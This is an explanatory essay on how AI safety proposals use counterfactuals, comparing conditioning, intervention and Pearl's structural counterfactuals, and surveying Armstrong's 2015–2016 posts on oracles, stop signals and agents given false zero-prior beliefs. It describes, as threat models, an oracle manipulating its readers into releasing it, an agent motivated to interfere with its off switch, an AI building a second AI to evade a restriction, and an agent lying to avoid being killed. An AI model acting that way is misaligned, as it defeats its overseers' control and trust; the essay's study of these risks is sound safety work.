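# Counterfactual reasoning in AI agents: setting a variable to zero without corrupting the world model

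## World models, conditioning and intervention

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about how things would be, or would have been, if some fact were different. Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it. Their designers want a machine to act as though one fact did not hold, such as that somebody will read its message or has pressed its off switch, while keeping the rest of its knowledge. This is hard to specify because facts have causes and consequences, so a machine that revises its belief about one fact will normally revise its beliefs about others too.

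The simplest case is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose its designers reward it for accurately forecasting company profits, and investors read the forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a toy model in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the figure the oracle announces. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast and the oracle announces 6, the company earns 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. To be right, the oracle has to announce a number p that satisfies p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which is 10.5. The profit is then 10.5, and the oracle gets a perfect score for an outcome it partly caused.

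This may be tolerable with profits. But an oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording can look for phrasings that make its predictions come true, as Koen Holtman observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). People who ask about future risks want warnings that stop the harm from happening. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and escaping would earn the oracle its highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then give that answer.

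*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes one remedy, an oracle that optimises its reward in the counterfactual world where no one reads its answer. Events in the actual world then don't affect that reward, so the oracle gains nothing by steering its readers. In the toy market, it would answer 6.

Let X = 1 if somebody reads the oracle's answer, as everyone expects, and X = 0 if nobody does. An oracle that treats X = 0 as evidence will shift its beliefs towards events that would explain it, such as the building burning down or the firm that commissioned the forecast going bankrupt. It will then forecast profits for a world with more fires and bankruptcies than the real one. A commenter on Armstrong's June 2015 forum post *An oracle standard trick* raised a similar worry, that an incorrect belief might make the oracle less accurate in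 other areas. Armstrong replied that his oracle has no incorrect beliefs and only acts as if it had one. What that reply commits him to depends on what exactly it means to suppose that X = 0.

### Agents, utilities and causal models

An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions for their expected results. It has a *world model*, a probabilistic account of how the world is, how it changes and how the agent's actions affect it. It also has a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. As a formula, with a for the action and Y for the outcome:

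EU(a) = Σ_y P(Y_a = y) U(y)

Here P(Y_a = y) is the probability that the outcome would be y if the agent did a. The agent takes the action with the highest sum. Any belief that bears on the outcome enters this sum, so an error in the world model can change which action the agent takes.

A world model needs more than correlations to answer questions about what would happen. Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses a model with two sets of variables. The *exogenous* variables U are background conditions that the model does not explain. The *endogenous* variables V each have an equation, v_i = f_i(v, u), that determines their value from the other variables and the background. The values of U therefore determine the values of V, and a probability distribution over U gives one over V.

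Take a human who supervises a machine and wants to stop it with probability 0.1. Let W = 1 if the human wants a stop. A stop signal X carries the wish to the machine, and the line is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of W. A fault reverses the signal. So X = 1 with probability 0.99 if the human wants a stop and 0.01 if not. The background has two variables, the wish and the fault, and they combine into four situations:

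| Human wants a stop | Fault on the line | Signal X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |

The table supports three different values for the probability that the human wants a stop, supposing that X = 0, and they differ by a factor of about 800.

### Conditioning

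To *condition* on X = 0 is to update as if one had observed it. The agent strikes out the two rows in which X = 1 and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

P(W = 1 | X = 0) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.891) ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.1%, which would be the correct belief if the agent really had received a 0, because the absence of a stop signal is good evidence that the human is content. Conditioning on an event changes the agent's beliefs about the event's causes as well as its effects. This is useful when the agent is learning from a real event, but risky when it is only pretending that the event happened.

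The risk grows as X = 0 becomes rarer. In a comment on a February 2015 post discussed below, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses about the world. The arithmetic is the same as in the table. When the ordinary explanations of X = 0 have almost no probability, the bizarre ones get most of the weight after rescaling.

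### Intervention

An *intervention*, written do(X = 0), sets the signal to 0 from outside, as if a technician had clamped the wire. In Pearl's definition one deletes the equation for X and puts the constant 0 in its place. All four rows of the table keep their probabilities, and only the entries in the signal column change. The human's wish has no way of responding to the clamp, so:

P(W = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.1

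The probability stays at 10%. The difference from conditioning carries over to any later event Y that depends on both the signal and the wish. If S is a set of variables that accounts for every common cause of X and Y (Pearl's "back-door criterion" states the exact condition), then

P(Y = y | X = 0) = Σ_s P(y | X = 0, s) P(s | X = 0)

P(Y = y | do(X = 0)) = Σ_s P(y | X = 0, s) P(s)

The formulas are identical except for the last factor. Conditioning weights each background state by its probability given X = 0, while intervention weights it by its prior probability. Suppose that when the signal reads 0, a human who wants a stop pulls the plug with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't want a stop never does. The chance of losing power is then about 0.1% conditional on X = 0, but 9% under do(X = 0).

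### The structural counterfactual

Now suppose the signal was in fact 1, the agent knows it, and the question is what would have happened had it been 0. Neither operation so far fits. Conditioning on X = 0 would contradict the observation, and do(X = 0), taken alone, ignores it. Pearl computes the *structural counterfactual* in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: update the probabilities of the background conditions on the evidence, from P(u) to P(u | e).
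2. *Action*: replace the equation for X by the constant 0.
3. *Prediction*: compute the quantity of interest in the altered model, with the updated background.

For the stop signal, abduction removes the rows in which X = 0. The remaining two have probabilities 0.099 and 0.009, which sum to 0.108. The probability that the human wanted a stop is therefore 0.099 / 0.108 ≈ 0.917, and the probability that the line was faulty is 0.083. Action then sets the signal to 0, which leaves the human's wish unchanged because the signal does not cause it. The counterfactual probability that the human wanted a stop is still about 92%, and the probability that this human pulls the plug is 0.9 × 0.917, or about 83%.

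Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences that philosophers have discussed since the 1970s. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the first, we add Oswald's innocence to what we already know, including that Kennedy was killed, and conclude that there was another killer. To judge the second, we imagine going back in time, change what Oswald did, and work out what would have followed, without assuming that Kennedy dies.

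The three-step recipe also covers conditioning and intervention. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), it reduces to ordinary conditioning when the action step is empty and to an intervention when the abduction step is empty. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that the recipe keeps the background the same in the actual and alternative worlds and changes a causal law to account for the difference, although one could instead keep the laws and look for a different past.

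Structural counterfactuals also require a more detailed world model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answers depend strongly on details of the model, including how the background noise enters. For example, suppose the agent learns that its stop signal of 1 was a false alarm, and we want to know whether the signal would have been 1 if the human *had* wanted a stop. In the model above, a fault reverses the signal, so with the same fault the signal would have been 0. If false alarms and missed signals instead come from two independent faults, each with a 1% chance, the probability of each signal given each wish is unchanged, but the signal would have been 1 with probability 99%. No amount of data on wishes and signals, even from experiments, could show which device the agent has. The 92% figure is the same for both devices, because it depends only on the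 probability of the wish given the signal.

### What the agent does with each figure

Give the agent three options. If the human does not want a stop, carrying on with the task is worth 10, asking the human first is worth 5 and stopping is worth 0. If the human does want a stop, the values are −200, −10 and 0. (The numbers are arbitrary, but a large penalty for working on against somebody's wishes seems reasonable.) The expected utilities are then:

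| Operation | Probability that the human wants a stop | Carry on | Ask first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on X = 0 | 0.1% | **9.8** | 5.0 | 0 |
| Intervention, do(X = 0) | 10% | −11.0 | **3.5** | 0 |
| Counterfactual, X was 1 | 92% | −182.5 | −8.8 | **0** |

So the agent carries on, asks or stops, depending on what its designers meant by "suppose".

None of these is the right answer in general. Designers might want a machine to behave, after a stop signal, as it would have behaved without one, perhaps only in part of its decision-making, so that it has no reason to interfere with the button. A machine that had really received a 0 would have believed the human was content and carried on. Conditioning reproduces that behaviour but gives the machine a badly wrong belief about the human. The structural counterfactual keeps that belief accurate, so the machine stops, which is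 sensible but is not how it would have behaved without the signal. Intervention returns the machine to the belief it held before any signal came, which ignores what it learned from receiving a 1.

The designers want behaviour that suits X = 0, but they also want accurate beliefs about everything that X = 0 should not affect, such as the human's wishes, the state of the building and the solvency of the firm. For the oracle, intervention largely meets both demands, since do(X = 0) removes only the reading of the answer and leaves the reasons for asking the question unchanged. It doesn't remove the consequences of *not* reading the answer. Another commenter on Armstrong's oracle post pointed out that people who have come to rely on superb predictions will react when the predictions stop. The oracle would then forecast how the stock market behaves when traders have lost its advice, or what an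 enemy does when the defences that relied on it fall into disarray. Those forecasts are correct for the world of do(X = 0), but they are rarely the ones anybody wanted. The causal definition leaves the causes of X unchanged, but the designer still has to decide which of its effects to keep.

### Armstrong's posts of 2015

Pearl's theory was already mature by the time anyone needed it for this purpose. Armstrong posed the problem for AI design in a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong in 2015. His later thinking was close in spirit to Pearl's, though he didn't use Pearl's notation.

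In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, his index of these posts, he identified a common theme: "if you want something, you have to define it, then code it". Nobody should expect good behaviour to arise as a by-product of some other part of the design.

He states his purpose most clearly in *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, from 11 March 2015. It opens with a parody of his own proposals, full of agents that believe other agents do not exist, and then explains what the proposals have in common. Each is an algorithm for a limited goal, such as obeying the spirit of a restriction, with a few components left undefined. One such component is an agent that believes something false, or acts as if it did. He wrote that he aimed to replace problems like "define human happiness" with problems like "define counterfactuals" or "pinpoint an AI's motivation", which should be fundamentally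 easier, at least for some agents that people design themselves.

The stop signal gives him some support, because each of the three operations can be defined in a few lines and nobody has a comparable definition of happiness. But those definitions assume a model in which X is a labelled variable with known causes, and an agent that learns its own world model may have no such variable.

"Counterfactual" also had more than one meaning in these discussions. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) proposed tying whatever the designers care about to a random event X that the AI cannot manipulate, and defining the counterfactual as X = 0. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that an agent also needs counterfactuals about its own choices. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player can cooperate or defect) against a copy of itself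 needs to consider whether the copy would also defect if it did. Armstrong answered that he meant only events that could have turned out differently, not the agent's own decision. The stop signal and the unread message are both events of the kind he meant.

In *Utility vs probability*, also from March 2015, Armstrong advised against simply making the agent believe that X = 0, because false beliefs are dangerous and may not be stable. When a commenter asked why, he said that the suggestions he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs had all seemed to fail. He then gave a better reason, which was that anyone who changes one probability must also keep all the related probabilities consistent with it. In June, in *The president didn't die*, he described an AI whose beliefs drift away from reality because it assumes a public event regardless of the evidence.

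The consistency problem is easy to exhibit with the stop signal. The probability calculus requires that

P(W = 1) = P(W = 1 | X = 0) P(X = 0) + P(W = 1 | X = 1) P(X = 1)

With the true values, the right-hand side is 0.0011 × 0.892 + 0.917 × 0.108 = 0.1, which matches the agent's probability that the human wants a stop. If P(X = 0) is set to 1 by hand, the right-hand side drops to 0.0011 and the two no longer match. The agent can give up the 0.1, which amounts to conditioning. Or it can keep the 0.1 and drop the link between the signal and what the human wants, as an intervention does. But if it drops that link in the model it learns from, it can never again use the stop signal to learn what the human wants.

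## What happens when a false belief is fixed in place

The most direct way to make an agent reason as if X = 0 is to give X = 1 a *zero prior*, a probability of exactly zero before any evidence comes in. No evidence can then change the agent's mind. When it observes some evidence e, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

P(X = 1 | e) = P(e | X = 1) P(X = 1) / P(e)

and with P(X = 1) = 0 the result is 0, however well X = 1 would explain e. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with odds. A probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log odds, and only infinitely strong evidence could bridge the gap between infinite and finite odds.

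Statisticians advise against assigning a prior probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone cannot refute or prove. Dennis Lindley named this advice *Cromwell's rule*. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted people to leave some chance, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. With a prior of zero, they would remain unconvinced even if many astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

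Philosophers call a closely related rule Regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports a betting argument for it, which is that anyone who gives zero probability to something possible will regard as fair a set of bets that can lose them money but can't win them any. It also reports a serious objection. If you think that every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely, your probability that the bias is exactly 0.5 is zero, and that seems coherent. So a zero probability is not always a mistake, but it is harder to justify when designers set P(X = 1) to zero, because they expect X = 1 to happen.

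Updating also breaks down if an agent observes an event to which it gave probability zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The philosopher John Earman concludes in *Believing the Unbelievable* that the standard fixes offer only temporary relief. The agents in this section mostly avoid the problem because they observe a newspaper or a film, for which some other explanation always has a little probability. Updating then shifts all the probability to the other explanations, so an agent with a zero prior can still learn, but everything it learns changes its other beliefs instead.

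### The president's death

In *Help needed: nice AIs and presidential deaths* (2015), Armstrong worked through the consequences with a thought experiment. The US president may or may not die of natural causes next 1 April. Programmers have somehow built an AI that will behave well if he dies, but nobody knows what it will do if he lives. Let X = 0 if he dies and X = 1 if he lives. Can the programmers make the AI behave just as well when X = 1?

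They have to do it without a definition of good behaviour. If they had one, they could simply require good behaviour in both cases. Armstrong was originally interested in how to get a larger benefit from a *reduced-impact* AI, a system designed to change the world as little as possible, and "nice" stood in for reduced impact. He picked the president's death because it matters a good deal without being overwhelming, unlike a butterfly's wingbeat or an asteroid strike. It is also public, so X can't be tied to an obscure physical accident that nobody would notice.

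To show how things could go wrong, he made the vice president a warmonger who will start a nuclear war on taking office but is otherwise harmless. It would then be good for the AI to launch a coup on 2 April if the president had died, but terrible if he had not.

Armstrong then listed six answers that fail. The most relaxed is that there may be no problem, because good behaviour will extend naturally. Suppose the AI follows the rule "if the vice president becomes president, launch a coup". That rule is safe in both worlds. But in every world where the president dies, it leads to the same action as the rule "launch a coup on 2 April", so we can't tell which rule the AI follows from its good behaviour given X = 0. A commenter suggested adding a line of code that checks whether the president is dead before starting any coup. Armstrong replied that we can patch the coup because we know about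 it, and that it was only an example of a general problem.

An AI that is forbidden to condition on X, the president's death, can still behave differently depending on whether the president has died, because other events carry the same information. The AI could condition on news reports of the death, or on some combination of events that would be almost impossible if the president were alive. A list of forbidden variables would have to include everything that the death affects, and an AI that couldn't use any of them would know very little about American politics.

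### Disbelieving the evidence and flipping the variable

The programmers could go further and use the zero prior, which makes the AI assume that the president died, whatever it sees. In Armstrong's account, the president keeps appearing in public, so the AI infers a vast conspiracy to conceal his death. When it investigates and finds nothing, it can only conclude that the conspiracy is larger and more powerful than it thought. If somebody shows it evidence that nobody could fake without breaking the laws of physics, it starts to believe that those laws are wrong.

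Each step of the AI's reasoning is sound. If someone thinks fraud is much more likely than telepathy, reports of spectacular telepathic feats will make them more confident that there is fraud, and they will usually be right. But the AI's reasoning takes it outside the conditions in which anyone knew it to be safe. The programmers had in mind a world where the president died and people reported it. They knew nothing about how the AI would behave if it came to believe in invisible conspirators and alternative physics.

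Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, imagined a design that avoids this. The AI keeps a full collection of models and updates them all normally on the evidence. Just before making a prediction, it changes X from 1 to 0 in each model. Because it learns only with X at its true value, it never has to explain away evidence that the president is alive.

The method fails when the variable is flipped, because changing one entry in a long list of data can enormously change the world the data describe. If the president's death makes nuclear war inevitable, then every flipped model describes a nuclear wasteland. The AI walks around a peaceful world, updates its models on what it finds there, and acts as if it were in the wasteland. In Armstrong's example, it wanders into a flower show where someone is talking about how hard it is to grow roses in southern Quebec, and infers that the soil there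 must be rather poor. It also concludes that the Quebec Anglican Protectorate must be misreporting its agricultural output, and decides to write to the Third God-Emperor of America, who does not exist, advising him to give up on the Protectorate.

Suppose the war would have left Paris in ruins, and both AIs are sent to the real city, which is undamaged. The disbelieving AI concludes that somebody has hidden the ruins from its senses and put up fake buildings. The AI with the flipped variable doesn't suspect a deception. It treats everything it sees as information about what stood there before the city was destroyed. When it sees an intact army barracks, it starts digging under the "rubble" to find out whether anything remains.

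The two designs apply the false assumption X = 0 at different stages. The disbelieving AI applies it while interpreting the evidence, which corrupts its world model. The AI with the flipped variable applies it afterwards, so its world model stays accurate but its predictions and actions are distorted. An engineer who inspected only what each AI had learned would find the conspiracy in the disbelieving AI at once, but would find nothing wrong with the other.

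The AI digging in Paris has arguably reasoned correctly. Starting from true evidence, it roughly follows Pearl's three steps for a structural counterfactual and correctly concludes that Paris *would* have been a crater if the president had died. Its error is acting on that conclusion in a world where he lived, and a better theory of counterfactuals would not fix this.

The damage depends on how much follows from X. With a peaceable vice president, the flipped models would describe a world much like the real one, and the AI's main error would be the president's name. A peaceable vice president would help the disbelieving AI much less, because it would still need a conspiracy to explain the man on television. If designers have to choose between the two methods, flipping looks better when X has few consequences, but neither is usable for an event as consequential as the president's death.

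### Restricting decisions and values

Armstrong's remaining two answers use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. X would have variables below it such as "warmongering president", "nuclear war" and "flower show". The programmers could require the AI's decisions to depend only on these lower variables. An AI that behaves well for each of their states when X = 0 should then behave well for the same states when X = 1.

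But a decision can be complicated. The AI might decide to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and acts differently depending on the answer. The decision to build it depends only on permitted nodes, but the second AI's programming makes its actions depend on X.

The programmers might instead restrict the AI's values by requiring a utility function that refers only to the states of the lower nodes. This works if the nodes are sensible, and "nuclear war" is sensible because a human chose it. But the mathematics also allows a node defined as "nuclear war if the president died, peace if he lived". An AI that tries to keep that node false will work to prevent nuclear war if the president died, which is the case where the AI is known to be safe, but it will work to prevent peace if he lived.

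One reader of the original problem suggested asking the AI what its counterpart in a world where the president had died would advise. Someone replied that the counterpart might have no idea what "nice" means in other worlds, and somebody else added that the AI might lie. Another reader proposed isolating the AI, giving it a false prior for an hour and then showing it enough evidence to correct the belief. This requires a prior close to zero but not exactly zero, and it helps only if the good behaviour outlasts the belief. The same reader observed that an AI that is safe only while it believes the president died becomes unpredictable as soon as someone persuades it otherwise.

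A third reader called the problem ill-posed, because "extending the niceness" means modifying the AI, and without a definition of niceness nobody can say which modifications count. Armstrong thought niceness could be extended without such a definition. The reader replied that this might be possible, but nobody would ever know whether it had worked. The reader seems right about testing. Armstrong could still look for a way to keep the AI's concepts the same in both worlds without defining niceness, and he attempted that repair.

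### The repair through natural categories

A node that means war in one world and peace in another resembles "grue" and "bleen", colour words that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as bleen if it is blue and has been observed before now, or green and has not been. Grue swaps the two colours. Someone who had grown up with these words could define green as "grue if observed before now, otherwise bleen", and would find our words as contrived as we find theirs. The form of a definition therefore doesn't show which concepts are natural.

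In *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, Armstrong looks to the evidence for the difference between green and grue, where grue means green at some times and blue at others. We can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and learn the time from a clock without knowing the colour. In our world, we never discover that something is currently grue while knowing neither. Armstrong contrasts this with an imagined planet that has green suns that always shine and a blue sun that rises and sets, so diamonds look green and then blue. Its inhabitants can identify a grue object by testing its hardness, and they find the concept useful (it is roughly what we call white).

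*Grue, bleen, and natural categories* turns this into a formula. Let Z be a yes-or-no variable, such as whether there is a nuclear war, and for each piece of evidence e compute

L(e) = log [ P(X = 0, Z = 1 | e) P(X = 1, Z = 0 | e) / ( P(X = 0, Z = 0 | e) P(X = 1, Z = 1 | e) ) ]

L measures how strongly X and Z go together. Z is a natural category, given X and the expected evidence, if L is the same whatever the evidence turns out to be. The variance of L measures how far Z is from meeting this condition. X and Z may depend on each other, as long as new evidence doesn't change how strongly they do.

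Leaving the warmonger aside, suppose the president's death and a nuclear war are independent, each with probability one half. A radiation reading will make war either three times as likely as peace or a third as likely. If Z is "war", L is 0 after either reading, so its variance is 0. If Z is "war if the president died, peace if he lived", L is log 9, about 2.2, after the first reading and −2.2 after the second. The two readings are equally likely, so the variance is about 4.8. The measure therefore detects the contrived definition of Z without anyone having to define "nice" or list the bad concepts in advance.

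Real evidence is messier, because somebody will write a sentence like "either it is green and the sun is up, or neither", and if the AI believes it at all, the variance is no longer zero for any concept. Armstrong could find no principled threshold. He proposed accepting Z if nobody can split off a more natural variable from it, but said he was unsure whether his definition captured that idea. He also warned that a powerful AI could change the evidence. For example, it could make bleen easier to observe than blue by smashing the clocks, hiding everything in boxes and installing bleen detectors everywhere.

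*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* applies the formula. An asteroid is approaching, and two AIs must aim a laser at it, one choosing the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each has a strong motive to keep its impact low if the other was never switched on (X = 0), although both almost certainly will be (X = 1). If the other AI is off, then choosing the right coordinate is harmless, because the laser will miss anyway. Each AI has to carry out its task by building a robot, and it may write the robot's goals only in terms of natural categories Z whose probabilities don't change too much with X:

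1/100 ≤ P(Z = z | X = 0) / P(Z = z | X = 1) ≤ 100

The robot will run into the other AI's robot, which would be almost impossible if X = 0. The ratio for that encounter is far outside the limits, so the robot's goals cannot refer to it and the robot carries on as planned. A well-aimed laser cuts the odds of an asteroid strike by a factor of only about ten, which is inside the limits. To keep the AIs from tampering with what counts as natural, Armstrong defined the evidence as a theoretical sample of space at the moment both are switched on, which neither AI can physically affect.

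Two of the ways this might fail are harmless because the AI does little or nothing. The dangerous failure is that the test for splitting variables accepts a bad category, after which the AI's behaviour is undefined. Participants in the discussion under the post found another weakness. The limits only control how much the AI may shift the probability of important events, and nobody would accept a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war. One suggestion was to tighten the limit to a factor of two and make an exception for the asteroid's fate. That might work for asteroids, but the designers would then have to name the outcome they want, which the method was meant to avoid. One participant wondered whether this was "the fatal flaw".

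Armstrong wasn't sure the idea was sound either. He said so at the end of the post, and a note at the top reads "I feel this post is unclear, and will need to be redone again soon". He kept working on the underlying question. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is about how to extend an AI's concepts sensibly to changed situations, such as the concept of a hot dog to a new combination of sausage and bread.

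### The agent that denies Kennedy's assassination

In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong (2016) considers a disbelieving AI that assigns a prior probability of zero to anyone ever having assassinated President Kennedy. X = 1 if the assassination happened, and X = 0 if it did not.

Suppose an agent has a fixed belief that nobody assassinates Kennedy. If it were in charge of his security in Dallas, it would recklessly send the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it would decide that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body was that of a twin or an actor. It would also treat the existing conspiracy theories as part of the cover-up, because they are all theories in which somebody killed the president.

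Over time the agent behaves more normally. Its attempts to expose the conspiracy fail, and it stops expecting anyone to confess. A conspiracy that has faked everything this well will presumably continue, so the agent comes to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination. If it is very thorough, it may abandon the conspiracy theory altogether. It is extremely unlikely that Oswald missed and Kennedy's head exploded at the same instant from unrelated natural causes, but the agent eventually considers this more likely than a perfect, undetectable conspiracy. It looks for other miracles, finds none, and concludes that there was a single unrepeatable one that left no physical trace. By then it expects almost the same future as someone who believes the standard story.

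A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the change. Suppose the agent considers only two explanations, a conspiracy and an unrepeatable miracle, and initially thinks the conspiracy is a million times more likely. Each inquiry has a 50% chance of exposing a conspiracy if there is one, and is certain to find nothing if there was a miracle. Each inquiry that finds nothing therefore halves the odds of a conspiracy, and after n of them the odds are 1,000,000 / 2ⁿ to 1.

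| Fruitless inquiries | Odds, conspiracy to miracle | Probability of a conspiracy | Predicted chance that the next inquiry exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 : 1 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 10 | 977 : 1 | 99.9% | 49.9% |
| 15 | 31 : 1 | 96.8% | 48.4% |
| 20 | 1 : 1.05 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 25 | 1 : 34 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 1 : 1,074 | 0.09% | 0.05% |

The two explanations become equally probable after about 20 inquiries, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The probability that somebody assassinated Kennedy is zero in every row, yet the agent's forecast of what the next inquiry will find goes from badly wrong to nearly right. Most of that change happens between the fifteenth and twenty-fifth inquiries, so a test after the fifteenth would show almost no improvement.

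The calculation assumes that a conspiracy leaves traces. If the agent also considers a perfect conspiracy that leaves none, then no number of fruitless inquiries will shift its belief from that conspiracy towards the miracle. The agent would still forecast correctly that nothing new will turn up. But it would also believe in an extraordinarily competent secret organisation, which could affect whom it trusts and how it acts. So convergence depends on which explanations the agent can consider and how much other evidence there is about them.

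When asked whether too little investigation might be a problem, Armstrong answered that the error is greatest after a *moderate* amount. Someone who never investigates loses little by disbelieving in the assassination. Someone who investigates a little comes to believe in hyper-efficient government conspiracies, and someone who investigates a lot comes to believe in miracles generally. Only a massive investigation narrows this down to a single miracle. The false belief is dangerous when the assassination matters to a prediction and the agent has few other relevant examples to learn from.

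Fixing a false belief in place has two problems as a way to make an AI safe. The early behaviour is unsafe, and an AI with any power could do a great deal of damage before it began to reason sensibly. Later, the belief stops affecting what the AI does. Armstrong describes the zero prior as "negated, not in theory but in practice", and counts this against any plan to control an agent forever with a false fact. For example, an AI that thinks the president is dead might, after enough investigation, conclude that he died and that an undetectable miracle put an exact copy in his place. It would then predict events just as an AI that knew he was alive would, and the programmers had no idea how such an AI would behave.

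Several readers questioned whether the belief becomes harmless. One, jollybard, imagined asking the agent whether Oswald murdered Kennedy and killing it if it got the answer wrong. Another replied that an agent that wanted to live would give whatever answer kept it alive, and jollybard granted that the example was a bit off. The objection still has some merit, because only the agent's expectations about observations converge. If its utility function refers to X itself, for instance by valuing worlds in which nobody murdered Kennedy, the zero prior can still change its choices no matter how much it investigates.

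Other readers asked whether an agent in this state would ever doubt its own sanity. Armstrong first said that an expected-utility maximiser has no model of itself. When a reader called Lumifer challenged this, he conceded that it could have one, but said the real obstacle was that the agent can change its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which has no effect on a probability of zero. Lumifer pointed out that people can retrace their reasoning and undo a mistake, and that a fallible Bayesian agent would benefit from the same ability. It probably would, but an agent that could revise its priors in this way could also discard the false belief its designers had given it.

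A reader called V_V objected to the whole approach, arguing that a clever enough oracle will realise that people build oracles to read their messages, and may infer that its builders planted a false belief. It would then still hold the belief formally but act as if it did not. Armstrong replied, as he had in 2015, that his oracle has no false belief, and added that it gets no utility from worlds in which somebody reads the message. That may answer the objection for his oracle, but not for an agent with a zero prior. V_V's prediction for such an agent closely resembles what happens to the Kennedy denier.

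HungryHobo, another reader, asked why the belief had to last, since an oracle composing a message only needs to be certain that nobody will read that message, and can accept that people have read all the earlier ones. Armstrong agreed that one can reset an oracle after each message, but said this would be trickier with an autonomous AI. A reset limits how long the agent faces evidence against its belief, but doesn't ensure that its other beliefs are sensible while it composes the message.

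Armstrong wanted the probability of any event B before the message to stay roughly the same, P(B | X = 0) ≈ P(B), while the probabilities of later events could change. The Kennedy denier instead has a false account of the past and accurate expectations about the future. An oracle needs to have an accurate account of the past but expect that nobody will read its answer. Armstrong hoped to arrange this by making the reading depend on a random event.

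## Which alternative world is meant when a variable is set to zero

An instruction to keep the past and change the future assumes that X = 0 picks out a single alternative world. It rarely does, partly because a zero can stand for different things. Imagine a computer that looks after a greenhouse and keeps a record with four entries, each of which could read 0:

- *Frost last night.* Here 0 means that an event did not occur. Frost depends on the weather, so the obvious alternative is a milder night, on which the neighbours' plants survived as well.
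- *Heater.* Here 0 means that a switch is off. The night is as cold as it was, and only the greenhouse is colder.
- *Water in the tank.* Here 0 is the lowest value of a quantity. The depth gauge must then read 0 too, and the water must have leaked, evaporated or run into the flower beds. The entry doesn't tell us which.
- *Soil moisture.* Here 0 means that the sensor sent no reading. The soil is as damp as before, and only the computer's information is different. A computer that took the 0 for bone-dry soil would flood the plants.

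A program that stores all four as the same symbol has lost the information it would need to tell them apart.

### The juror and the brawl

Armstrong compares several alternative worlds in his post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* In his example, a man called RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that the conviction is spent, and tells the jury to disregard the statement's implications and "act as if RM was not involved in the street brawl". Let X = 1 if RM took part in the brawl and X = 0 if he did not.

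Armstrong gives the juror a small causal model in which every link holds with probability 99.9%. If RM took part, he is of bad character. Given the other evidence, he is guilty if he is of bad character. The journalist and the judge would have said what they did if RM took part, but not otherwise. A juror who reasons normally from this model will convict. Armstrong describes four ways to obey the judge.

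The *causal* counterfactual is do(X = 0). The juror cuts the brawl off from its causes, sets it to false and keeps everything the court has heard. But in a world without the brawl, the two remarks need another explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the journalist would make this claim by honest mistake in one trial in a thousand, and that the judge would independently make the matching mistake equally rarely. The probability of both mistakes is one in a million. A conspiracy that put pressure on both people might have a probability of one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times larger. The juror ends up about 91% sure that there was a conspiracy to frame the defendant, takes this as evidence that he is innocent, and acquits.

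The judge obviously didn't mean that. On that reading, the juror would grow more suspicious with every further witness to the brawl, like the AI that had to believe the president was dead.

Much of this trouble comes from carrying the journalist's remarks over into the alternative world. In Pearl's structural counterfactual, the remarks are evidence about the actual world, and the juror uses them only in the abduction step. In the prediction step, the juror works out what the journalist would have said if there had been no brawl to report. The journalist would probably have said nothing, so the alternative world contains no remarks that a conspiracy would have to explain.

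Armstrong also objects that the result of the causal version depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose the jury has seen RM's Montague gang tattoo and knows that everyone in the gang took part in the brawl. If gang membership led to the brawl, do(X = 0) cuts that link. The juror must then believe that RM is in the gang, that everyone in the gang took part, and that RM did not. If the brawl was instead an initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership, and do(X = 0) leaves it in place. Setting X to 0 then makes RM's membership less likely, and the juror needs another explanation for the tattoo.

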